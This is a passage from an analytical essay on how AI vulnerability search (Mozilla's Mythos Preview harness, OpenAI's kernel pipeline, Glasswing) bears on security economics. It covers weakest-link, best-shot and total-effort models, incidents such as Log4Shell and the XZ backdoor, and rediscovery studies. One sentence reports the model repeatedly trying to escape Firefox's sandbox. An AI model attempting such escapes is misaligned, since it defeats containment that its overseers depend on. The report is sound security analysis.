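The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which develops Firefox. Anthropic first searched the browser with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), an economic analysis of AI bug-finding, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks, and Mozilla accepted 22 of Anthropic's 112 reports as vulnerabilities.

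Mozilla then built its own harness, the software that directs a model and gives it tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the harness starts many copies of the model on separate virtual machines and instructs each to find a bug in a particular file. Each copy has to write and run a test case, which filters out suspected bugs that can't be reproduced. Further steps remove known bugs and pass the rest to engineers. With Mythos Preview in this harness, Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs for Firefox 150. It rated 180 high, meaning that normal browsing could trigger them, 80 moderate and 11 low. A single high-rated bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, which has other layers of protection.

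The harness and the amount of searching changed along with the model, so the rise from 22 to 271 can't be credited to the model alone. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques. Its April 2026 figures are a better guide to how much one searcher can cover. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found about 308 (73%) of them. The other 115 came from outside reporters, other models and older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview might have found many of those later, but the figures don't show that one searcher makes the others unnecessary.

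Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, was more optimistic. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". If so, one thorough search would bring a lasting benefit. The engineers who ran the search wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. They also saw the model repeatedly try and fail to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed with an earlier design change. Such failed attempts are also useful, because they give everyone some evidence that a defence works.

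### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI started its own open-source programme, Patch the Planet, in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers first ask maintainers what they need. They then reproduce each finding, check it against what the project counts as an attack, and remove duplicates before reporting it. OpenAI says this step is necessary because even its strongest models produce many false positives. The programme has reported more than 2,000 issues in 72 codebases. In a comment published by Trail of Bits, one maintainer describes long-lived flaws that several audits and an extensive AI search had already missed. This supports the idea that some searchers are much better than others, but it also gives reason to doubt that any one search is complete.

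In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a much larger search of a single target, the Linux kernel. It describes an automated pipeline that looks for flaws, validates them, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them and drafts repairs. One run found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the agents built a working attack for each. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. OpenAI also found that stronger models discovered more flaws, which supports the best-shot argument, though a higher count does not prove that a stronger model finds every flaw a weaker one does.

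Google's security company Mandiant has run an AI discovery tool for ten months. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the tool found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days during an investigation into the theft of a company's code. The tool has produced tens of thousands of findings, but only 12 CVEs so far. Microsoft searches its own products as a Glasswing partner. Lbath and colleagues list it with Mozilla and Google's Chrome team as vendors that shipped many times more fixes than before, but the number of fixes doesn't measure how many flaws remain.

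### What a finding costs

Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs that found the most publicised flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and several dozen others. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and calculate that each reported finding cost at most $417 to $833. The run that found the famous flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. OpenAI's kernel search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each flaw that came with an attack and a draft repair.

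These sums cover computing but not the labor of checking the results. Pesoli and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour takes half an hour to two hours to check each of the 112 Firefox reports. Checking would then add $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. This can be as much as the cost of making the discovery, even though sending a report costs almost nothing.

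Even so, one search is a bargain if it serves everyone. If a hundred companies each paid $1.2 million for the kernel search, they would spend $120 million, and $118.8 million of that would be wasted if their searches found the same flaws. But many companies and most governments could afford $1.2 million, so the cost of searching is no longer much of a reason to have so few searchers.

### Candidates and confirmed flaws

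All these numbers are open to doubt, and the security writer Bruce Schneier questioned them early. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy", complained that Anthropic withheld the details and pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Outside firms found that 90.6% of the flaws they reviewed were real. But they had reviewed only 28% of the flaws that the model rated high or critical, and the 90.6% does not cover the nearly 17,000 that the model rated lower. Reviewers also rated 493 of the 1,587 real flaws below high, so the model had exaggerated the severity of those flaws.

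"Real" is also a generous category, because Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard counts duplicates and findings that the maintainer will not fix as true positives. A finding can therefore count as a true positive without improving security. The dashboard's "candidates" are all the distinct crashes or suspicions that Claude produced, before any checking.

The November figures have caused similar confusion. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared its criticism with Anthropic's own figures and judged that part of it rested on a misreading. The 37,966 are entries in a public ledger, and Anthropic adds entries before it notifies maintainers. Lbath and colleagues count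 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by then. The ledger also leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software, so outsiders cannot check most of the 129,000.

VulnCheck's strongest example concerns curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In such cases, maintainers have to validate the findings of Anthropic's scanner themselves, so a success rate measured on expert-reviewed findings is a poor guide to the accuracy of unreviewed ones.

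Anthropic has made some of its claims checkable by publishing, for each finding, a hash (a short code computed from the full report). When it later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the report existed when the hash was published and has not changed since. Until then, outsiders have to trust that the flaw exists.

Early evidence went against Schneier's claim about other models for attacks, but less clearly for discovery. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to turn the same set of Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's own older model, so the test doesn't show how its rivals' best models would compare. Even if several companies can search equally well, the best-shot argument still holds, because any one of them could do the job. Users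 would also depend less on Anthropic.

### Who may use the strongest models

Anyone can use a published repair, but the owner of the model that found the flaw decides who may use the model, as in Rosenzweig's cinema. The search is therefore partly excludable. Users of the 1,000 scanned projects benefit without using the model themselves, but a company with private code, or a maintainer whose project nobody has scanned, gets little without access to the model.

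In June 2026 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), applicants must meet security requirements and have code that could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. CyberMaterial reported that OpenAI similarly limited access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, at first to about 30 partners. Both companies have since widened access to vetted security teams.

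Zemlin objects to reserving the best tools for those "with the cash and the headcount" and wants maintainers to get them free. OpenAI argued in April for "democratizing" AI defence, though its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) concedes that attackers use the same capabilities. Anthropic replies that no company yet has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, so a general release would make attacks cheaper for almost anyone. Both sides have a point, because wide access helps defenders only if they find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

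Restricting access to a model delays attackers only for a limited time. In June Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview. Anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights. Lbath and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which it produced complete browser attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Defenders have used it too, and TechSpot (2026) credits it with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. At best, then, restriction gave the chosen defenders a few months to search the most important code first. By the autumn, withholding Mythos Preview from ordinary maintainers no longer stopped attackers from getting a comparable tool.

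### Few providers and their choices

The best-shot model predicts that few will search and that each able company may wait for another. The leading AI companies did not wait in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both searched Firefox, Linux and OpenBSD within a few months, probably because doing so publicly gains them customers and reputation. The prediction of few searchers does not fit well either. CVE records from January to October 2026 credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations that had never had one before. Few records name the tool used, so many newcomers may be using the same handful of AI models. Best shot could then describe the companies that build those models better than the people who search with them.

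Users also have trouble learning whether somebody has already searched on their behalf. Anthropic keeps a project's name secret until the disclosure period ends because attackers read the ledger too. By November it had made only 7,349 of its 37,966 entries public. A bank that depends on an obscure component usually can't tell whether Anthropic has searched it thoroughly, briefly or not at all, so it doesn't know if free riding is safe.

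That bank also depends on choices it has no part in. Anthropic decides which projects to scan, how fast to report and which partners to admit. OpenAI and Trail of Bits select from the maintainers who apply. Both programs give priority to widely used software, which is sensible for each of them. But if every strong searcher does the same, the most popular components get several searches and the obscure ones may get none.

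## The case for weakest link: the least maintained component decides

An attacker who wants to break into that bank can ignore the components that Anthropic and OpenAI have searched. The bank's software has the flaws of all its dependencies, and one exploitable flaw may be enough. In the conference talk *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, Cable (2026) warned that finding more flaws in shared libraries leaves the applications built on them more exposed. On the weakest-link view, another search of Linux or Firefox does little to protect the bank.

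### What protected neglected code

Attackers could always have targeted obscure components, but there were too few experts to search everything. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) summarises and accepts an argument that the computer scientist Adam Chlipala based on this shortage. The few people who could find exploitable flaws spent their time on software for which the zero-day market paid well. Most other code was protected only because it wasn't worth the trouble. Cheap automated search removes that protection from everyone who runs neglected code.

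As an invented example, suppose a flaw in an obscure component would earn an attacker $5,000, but finding it takes $20,000 worth of an expert's time. The attacker leaves the component alone, however careless its code. If an AI search finds the same flaw for $800, close to the upper estimate by Pesoli and colleagues for one finding in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, the attacker can make $4,200 from the unchanged code, less the cost of turning the flaw into a working attack.

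*Vulnerability Finding*, a commentary on the first AI discoveries of 2026, supports the claim that most software never got as much attention as the leading projects. It notes that the early finds included misuse of strcpy, an old function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Programmers have known of this danger for decades, so such flaws probably survived because few capable people had looked. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on open-source code, including libraries inside proprietary products, because flaws are easier to find when the source code is available.

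Under Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme, a product can pass with a known, unrepaired flaw if exploiting it is beyond the level of attacker the certificate covers. Evaluators score the time and expertise an attack requires, and AI reduces both. Sistany points out that certifiers review a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

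Cheap search also helps defenders. Chlipala expects developers to scan their code before releasing it and to prove mathematically that it lacks whole categories of flaw. Sistany agrees but gives much more weight to software that is already running. Scanning before release requires control over how the software is built, a proof requires a precise specification, and most old software has neither. Attackers can use cheap search immediately, but Sistany expects the transition to safer code to take about a decade. Sistany doesn't measure how much exposure this leaves, and concedes that the restricted models of early 2026 showed what AI could do, not what it would cost an ordinary attacker. The public release of GLM-5.3 weakens that reservation.

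### A minimum or a product

"One flaw is enough" can be modelled in two ways. Suppose a program has 200 components. Of these, 199 each have a 0.999 probability of being safe over the coming year, and one neglected component has a probability of 0.5. Under a strict minimum, the program is as safe as its worst component. If the components fail independently and any failure lets the attacker in, the probability that the program is safe is the product of all 200 probabilities.

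| Change | Strict minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Make the 199 good components perfect | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raise the neglected component to 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.82 |

The minimum is the right formula if attackers differ only in skill, so that anybody who can break a strong component can also break the weak one. The product is the right formula if attackers try every component and sometimes succeed by chance. Open-source components probably fall between the two, because an attacker's tools may work well on one kind of code and badly on another.

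Both formulas favour working on the neglected component, but under the product the other 199 also matter. Although each is nearly perfect, together they account for the difference between 0.82 and 1. Suppose, as in the two-company model, that a component with effort *x* is safe with probability 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup>. Under the product, a small amount of extra effort still raises the program's safety about 1,000 times as much at the neglected component as at any other.

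The weakest component decides a program's security only when it is much worse than the rest. If each of 200 components has a 0.99 probability of being safe, the program is safe with a probability of only 0.13. Making any one component perfect raises this to just 0.14, so there is no weakest link to repair. A large program can be unsafe even when its components are safer than this. With 1,180 components, the average in Black Duck's audits, a probability of 0.999 for each gives only 0.31 for the program. In such cases security depends on how well all the components are maintained, which is closer to total effort.

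### When attackers choose

These calculations treat attacks as chance events, but attackers choose their targets and learn from what happens. Grossklags and colleagues modelled this as a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker breaks into whichever company has the lowest protection and leaves the others unharmed. The model fits a criminal who needs some machines to send spam from and doesn't care whose they are. Under weakest link, a poorly protected company endangers the others, but in this game it keeps them safe by being an easier target.

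If the attack on the least protected company always succeeds, the game has no equilibrium in which each company sticks to one level of protection. The company at the bottom can always gain by moving just above the next one. In equilibrium companies randomise instead, and each buys full insurance with probability

1 − (*c*/*pL*)<sup>1/(*N*−1)</sup>

where *N* is the number of companies. With the earlier figures, an expected loss *pL* of 10 and an insurance cost *c* of 4, this is 60% for two companies, 10% for ten and 1% for a hundred. In a large group somebody else is probably the easiest target, so companies increasingly gamble on having just enough protection. Grossklags and colleagues also consider an attacker whom full protection can stop. If protection costs no more than insurance, the only equilibrium with fixed levels then has every company protecting fully, since one that let its protection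 slip would make itself the sole target.

When companies share a component, it is harder for one of them to avoid an attack by being slightly better protected than the others. In the model, companies that tie for the lowest protection all suffer the attack. Until a fix exists, all the companies that use a faulty component in the same exposed way are tied, however much they spend on the rest of their security.

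*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models a single defender with many targets. The attacker and defender divide their forces among the targets at the same time, and the larger force wins each target. If the network fails when any target falls, the attacker in every equilibrium hits just one target, chosen at random. The defender would reinforce that target if the choice were predictable. Because it isn't, the defender has to worry about all of them, while the attacker needs forces for only one attack.

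That result depends on the larger force being certain to win. In an earlier model by Clark and Konrad, which Kovenock and Roberson compare with theirs, a larger force only improves the odds, and the attacker attacks every target. When the larger force was certain to win, laboratory subjects followed the single-attack prediction more than 80% of the time. When it only improved the odds, they attacked all the targets less than 30% of the time and still attacked only one almost 45% of the time. A cheap AI search of a company's dependencies is closer to Clark and Konrad's model, because every run has some chance of success and the searcher can afford to try every dependency. Being one of a thousand possible targets then no longer protects an obscure component.

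Both kinds of model leave out what defenders learn from earlier attacks. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Böhme and Moore studied a defender who is unsure which link is weakest and an attacker who strikes the easiest one each period. In their model, it can be rational for the defender to wait for an attack and then repair the link that was hit, even when good defences are available in advance.

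Suppose a company has ten weak spots, each costing 1 to repair. Three are easy enough to attract attackers, but the company doesn't know which. Repairing all ten costs 10. If the company instead waits to repair each spot until it has been attacked, and each attack does 2 in damage, three repairs and three attacks cost it 9. If cheap AI search makes six spots worth attacking, waiting costs 18, and repairing all ten in advance becomes cheaper. If the company can use the same kind of search to identify those six first, it can repair just them for 6.

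Waiting makes sense only if the company notices the first attack and survives it. Companies that share a component have another reason to wait, because a break-in at one can reveal the weak component to all of them. Each may therefore hope that another is broken into first, which is a form of free riding even though this is a weakest-link problem.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Four well-known incidents involved components that most users gave little thought to. The table shows the time from the first release containing each problem to its public disclosure.

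| Incident | Maintainers | Time in released versions | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, April 2014 | OpenSSL: one full-time developer and a few volunteers | 2 years | Neel Mehta of Google and, separately, engineers at Codenomicon |
| Log4Shell, December 2021 | Log4j: volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation | 8 years | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud |
| XZ Utils backdoor, March 2024 | One unpaid maintainer, later joined by the attacker | 5 weeks | Andres Freund of Microsoft |
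| Brotli, October 2026 | Google | 8 years | Khai Tran and Sylvie Mayer of OpenAI Codex Security |

OpenSSL encrypts connections for a large part of the web. Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, let an attacker send a server a short message that gave a false length and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory. That memory might contain passwords or the secret key that proved the site's identity. The project received only about $2,000 a year in donations at the time, and large technology companies began to fund it only after Heartbleed. Companies with excellent security of their own were exposed because they relied on the same understaffed project, as the weakest-link view predicts.

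OpenSSL released a fix on the day Heartbleed was disclosed, and the largest websites installed it within about two days. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that about 3% of the popular sites with encrypted connections were still vulnerable almost two months later. Only 10% of the vulnerable sites had replaced their certificates, which they needed to do in case somebody had already stolen their keys.

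Log4j, a component for Java programs, records events such as failed logins. In the affected versions, a certain pattern in the recorded text caused Log4j to fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker could take over a server just by typing the pattern into a login form or a chat message in the game Minecraft. The first fix was incomplete, and the volunteers released several more that month.

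Repairs spread slowly because many companies did not know where they had Log4j. Google's open-source team examined the affected packages in the main public store of Java components and found that in over 80% of them the flaw was more than one level down the dependency chain, so several projects might have to update in turn before a company could install a repaired product. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Log4Shell is the clearest weakest-link case of the four because a company that repaired 99 systems and overlooked one was still open to attack.

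A shortage of maintainers may have contributed to both flaws, but more maintainers might not have prevented them. A second OpenSSL developer had reviewed the faulty code before accepting it. A user had contributed the dangerous Log4j feature, which worked as intended. Both components were also extremely popular, which made them such worthwhile targets. These cases support looking after popular components that have few maintainers. They are weaker evidence that the least maintained component determines the security of every program, because attacking that component may gain an attacker very little.

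### The XZ Utils backdoor

Lasse Collin maintained the file compression software XZ Utils unpaid and had written publicly about his limited energy and mental health problems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By 2024 Jia Tan could publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux machines through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login.

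The choice of target fits the weakest-link view well. OpenSSH has experienced maintainers, so the attacker chose a compression library that some versions of Linux load alongside it. The attacker exploited the library's shortage of maintainers rather than an existing flaw, so no search of the earlier code, however thorough, would have prevented the attack.

The defence succeeded through a best shot, since one person's alertness protected everybody even though thousands of others had noticed nothing. Freund noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ and published the finding on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors returned to older versions of XZ within days. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so few ordinary users had anything to repair, and no attack through it is known. But this success depended on luck,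 because Freund was measuring a database's performance, not checking XZ for backdoors, and nobody had the job of doing what Freund did.

### The Brotli flaw

Google developed and still maintains Brotli, a compression library that makes web pages load faster, so the Brotli incident does not fit the pattern of a project maintained by an exhausted volunteer. Developers have built the library into much other software, including Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers.

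Brotli divides compressed data into blocks. Broccoli2Shell (2026), an anonymous website about the flaw, explains that the decoder treated an impossible switch between blocks as a sign that more data was coming. It therefore kept adding the attacker's data to an eight-byte buffer and wrote past the end. This could crash the program, leak the contents of its memory or let the attacker run code.

Google's developers fixed the code on 27 February 2026. According to Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, they published no new release or security notice, leaving the fix publicly visible for eight months. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) notes that anyone comparing the old and new code could have found the flaw long before most users heard of it.

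Tran and Mayer reported the problem to Node.js before the public warning, according to *Brotli flaw CVE-2026-111497 hits Node.js, Python and Bun*. Google and Node.js released fixed versions on 21 October. Five days later, the security company ELLIO reported that its sensors had recorded attempts to exploit the flaw. One good report had prompted repairs in many products, as the best-shot view predicts. However, the discovery gives little support to Chlipala's argument, because Brotli was widely used code from a rich company. The other three incidents do not show attackers using AI to search neglected components either.

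Repair was much less centralised. Brotli's decoder is small and has no dependencies, so developers had copied it into databases, font software and extensions for several programming languages. OpenSourceMalware explains that each copy needs its own repair. Updating the operating system's copy of Brotli does not fix the private copy in Node.js, for example.

Maintenance varied widely between copies. Microsoft's .NET still had an unrepaired copy on 24 October, but two days later Kovacs (2026) reported in *Node2Shell* that Microsoft had patched the flaw. Projects that use Bazel, a tool for building software, get components from a registry that offered five versions of Brotli, all vulnerable. The Bazel team added a repaired version on 26 October, after OpenSourceMalware alerted it, but projects set to use an old version will keep using it until somebody changes the setting. Node.js 20, 23 and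 25 will never get a repair because the Node.js project no longer supports them.

Finding the copies was also difficult. The CVE record named Google's project but not the Python packages that contain the same decoder, so several scanners did not reliably flag those packages. A company could have fixed everything its scanner listed and still had a vulnerable copy.

The weakest link here was the least maintained copy of the decoder that an attacker could reach, rather than the least maintained project. Rapid7, a security company whose advice Zorz reports, notes that an affected decoder is dangerous only if an application uses it on data that an attacker controls. Some independently written decoders were also safe. Broccoli2Shell reports that the Java, JavaScript and C# versions could not reach the bug, and the Rust version returned an error. Rewriting an existing decoder limited the damage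 in this case, although it looks like wasted effort on the best-shot view.

### Layers are not a chain

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman rejects the comparison of security to a chain because well-designed systems have spare protection, much as an aircraft can land after losing an engine. An attacker who gets past a company's firewall still has to evade network monitoring and the antivirus software on each computer. Hoepman suggests thinking of security as a wall that people shoot at. Breaking one protection makes a hole, but an attacker usually needs several holes to make a gap big enough to crawl through.

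In Kovenock and Roberson's terms, such layers form a best-shot network, in which the defender needs to hold only one target and the attacker has to win them all. Firefox's extra layers of protection work this way. Such networks are a serious objection to the simple claim that one flaw is enough. Even in the Brotli attack, monitoring might have served as a second defence by catching a real attacker between attempts, since Zorz reports that Imperva, a security company, needed multiple attempts before it could run its own code on Node.js.

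But the neglected component still matters when there is a second layer. Suppose the earlier program with 200 components also had a layer that stopped 90% of the attacks that got through any of them.

| Change | Without the layer | With an independent layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Make the 199 good components perfect | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Raise the neglected component to 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

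The layer does more for the program than either repair could alone, which supports Hoepman. Repairing the neglected component would still bring the largest remaining gain, though a smaller one than without the layer. A company with several entrances also needs layers behind each one. Kovenock and Roberson's model includes the case where an attacker needs to break through only one of several layered networks, and the defender then faces a weakest-link problem again, this time between networks.

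The calculation also assumes that the layer and the program fail independently. If both contain the same neglected component, a flaw in that component may defeat both at once. Zorz's list of affected software includes both Node.js and Envoy, a program that companies place in front of their applications to manage traffic. If one flaw does defeat both the layer and the program in the example, the probability that the program is safe drops from 0.94 to 0.49, only 0.08 more than the 0.41 without the layer.

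## The case for total effort, and whether searchers find the same flaws

On the total-effort view, no single searcher is good enough, whether the target is Firefox or a forgotten copy of a decoder. Different people, different tools and even repeated runs of one AI model find different flaws, so security grows with the total amount of searching. Some results from 2026 support this view. More than a quarter of Mozilla's April fixes came from sources other than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's search of OpenBSD combined the findings of many runs, though from outside it looks like one strong effort.

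### Many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Raymond meant that a bug that baffles one person will be obvious to someone else, perhaps because they know that part of the code better. For any one bug this is a best-shot claim, since only the person best placed to see it matters. But if that person is different for each bug, and nobody knows in advance who it will be, a project finds more bugs by having more people look.

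People can use a program without reading its code. In 2024 the curl project published a flaw, CVE-2024-11053, that had been in its code for nearly 25 years. The median age of curl's security problems is over seven years, according to a summary on daily.dev. AI makes it much cheaper to examine every line, but a thousand copies of one model may not find many more flaws than a single copy.

Anderson and Moore apply the total-effort rule to testing and the weakest-link rule to programming, so they advise hiring more testers but fewer programmers. Suppose each programmer has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, and each tester finds 20% of the flaws, independently of the others. Going from five programmers to ten raises the chance of at least one serious flaw from 23% to 40%. Going from five testers to ten raises the share of flaws found from 67% to 89%. If the testers instead all use the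 same tool and find the same flaws, the share found stays at 20% however many are hired.

### Finding a flaw before attackers do

Another reason to want many searchers is speed. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who compete to be first to find a flaw. Good hackers report what they find, and bad ones exploit or sell it. Each hacker chooses to examine one system or none. A hacker's chance of being first is their weight, which rises with skill, divided by the total weight of everyone examining that system. Hackers can examine an open system at no cost but incur a cost to examine a closed one, whose owner hides how it works.

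Bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw than good ones do, so more of them are willing to pay that cost, and closed systems attract relatively more attackers. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to be first at an open system than at a closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to be. The number of hackers need not be very large. If each of a large number of hackers is equally likely to pick a given system, and five do so on average, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

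Park and Park do not discuss aggregation rules, but in their model the defenders' chance of being first depends on the sum of their weights, so total effort is a reasonable label. With eight good hackers and two bad ones, all equally skilled, a good one is first 80% of the time. With sixteen good ones, this rises to 89%. The extra eight help even if they find nothing that the first eight would have missed. Duplicate work is therefore less wasteful than a pure best-shot argument implies while attackers are also searching.

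The model assumes that good and bad hackers have the same range of skill, and that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. The advantage of openness comes entirely from the extra cost of examining closed systems. If AI tools eliminated that extra cost, the advantage would disappear.

### What ten searchers find together

The choice between best shot and total effort depends mainly on overlap. Take a program with 100 flaws and ten searchers who each find 10 of them. If they all find the same flaws, they find 10 together, and nine of the searches added nothing. If they search independently, a flaw escapes all ten with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.35, so together they find about 65. In general, *n* independent searchers who each find a share *p* of the flaws together find

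1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This is the formula from the two-company example in another form. Each searcher adds 0.105 to the sum *F*, and the share of flaws found is 1 − e<sup>−*F*</sup>. Independent searching therefore follows the total-effort rule exactly, with diminishing returns. If the searches are identical, the best-shot rule applies instead.

Some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose each searcher has a 55% chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and a 5% chance of finding each of the other 90. Each searcher still finds 10 on average, but their findings overlap much more than those of independent searchers would if every flaw were equally hard to find.

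| The ten searchers' findings | Flaws that two searchers share | Found by all ten together | New flaws from the tenth searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten easy flaws, 90 hard ones | 3.3 | 46 | 2.8 |
| Independent, all flaws equally hard | 1 | 65 | 3.9 |
| No overlap | 0 | 100 | 10 |

In the uneven case, the first two searchers already share a third of their findings, but the tenth still adds 2.8 flaws. All ten searchers soon find the easy flaws, so later searches find new flaws only among the hard ones.

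Overlap can also make the number of remaining flaws seem smaller than it is. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. If two searchers each find 10 flaws and share one, the same method gives 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 flaws, which is correct in the independent case. In the uneven case they share 3.25 on average, and the estimate drops to 31, although there are still 100. A maintainer who receives many duplicate reports therefore can't conclude that the searchers have found nearly everything.

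### Rediscovery before AI

Researchers were arguing about overlap long before AI could find flaws. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether the people who find and publish flaws do any measurable good. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it while many users have yet to install the fix. Call the cost of the attacks that follow *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the finder stays silent, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw, which has probability *p<sub>r</sub>*. Rescorla assumed, to favour publication, that this person is always an attacker. There is then a period of secret attacks, costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

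*p<sub>r</sub>* · (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If public attacks would cost 8 and secret ones 2, for example, the probability of rediscovery has to be above 80%.

To estimate *p<sub>r</sub>*, Rescorla assumed that searchers find flaws in random order, because they look at different parts of a program. The probability of rediscovery then can't exceed the share of all flaws that anybody will ever find. Rescorla searched a government database of flaws for signs that the supply was running out. When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline in the rate of discovery. Even an analysis biased towards finding a decline gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years. If the supply isn't shrinking, rediscovery is very rare and publishing does harm. If it is shrinking slowly, somebody will find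 each flaw eventually, and staying silent only postpones the cost. With future costs discounted at 3% to 12% a year, Rescorla's figures imply that publishing is worthwhile if secret attacks cost at least an eighth to a half as much as public ones.

Rescorla assumes, as the total-effort case does, that searchers rarely find the same flaw. If so, each searcher adds something, but each repair is unlikely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found.

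Three later studies measured rediscovery directly. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins for flaws credited to more than one finder, then checked published reports or wrote to the finders to confirm that they had worked separately. For one flaw in 2004, three people sent independent reports within about two months. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart used a private group's collection of secret flaws. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris searched the records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android and OpenSSL.

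| Study | Flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with credited finders, 2002–2004 | An independent report while Microsoft was preparing the fix | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret flaws in a private collection, 2002–2016 | Somebody else found the flaw and it became public | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 reported flaws | Reports from two different parties | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

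The differences come partly from the data each study had. Ozment could count only rediscoveries made before Microsoft released a fix, usually within three months, and Microsoft may not always have credited a second finder. CyberScoop reports that the rates in the RAND study vary with the time interval. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls RAND's collection small and possibly unusual. The security company Flashpoint objects that RAND probably knew when a flaw was first discovered but seldom when it was discovered again, which could be long before the flaw became public. Private groups may also look for different flaws from those that public researchers report, which would make overlap between the two low even if it were high within each.

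Herr and colleagues, by contrast, at first counted too many rediscoveries, because the original version of their study relied on Chrome's own duplicate labels. Many of these labels marked automatic reports from Google's testing system, or several reports from one person. The researchers rechecked the records by hand, kept only cases with two different parties, and published lower rates for both browsers. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

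Even the highest of these rates is far from complete overlap, but as Ozment concluded, they are high enough to refute the idea that rediscovery is negligible. Ozment listed several reasons why people find the same flaws, including newly fashionable types of flaw, small areas of critical code and, first on the list, similar tools. By 2026 thousands of searchers were using a handful of similar AI models.

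### Duplicates in 2026

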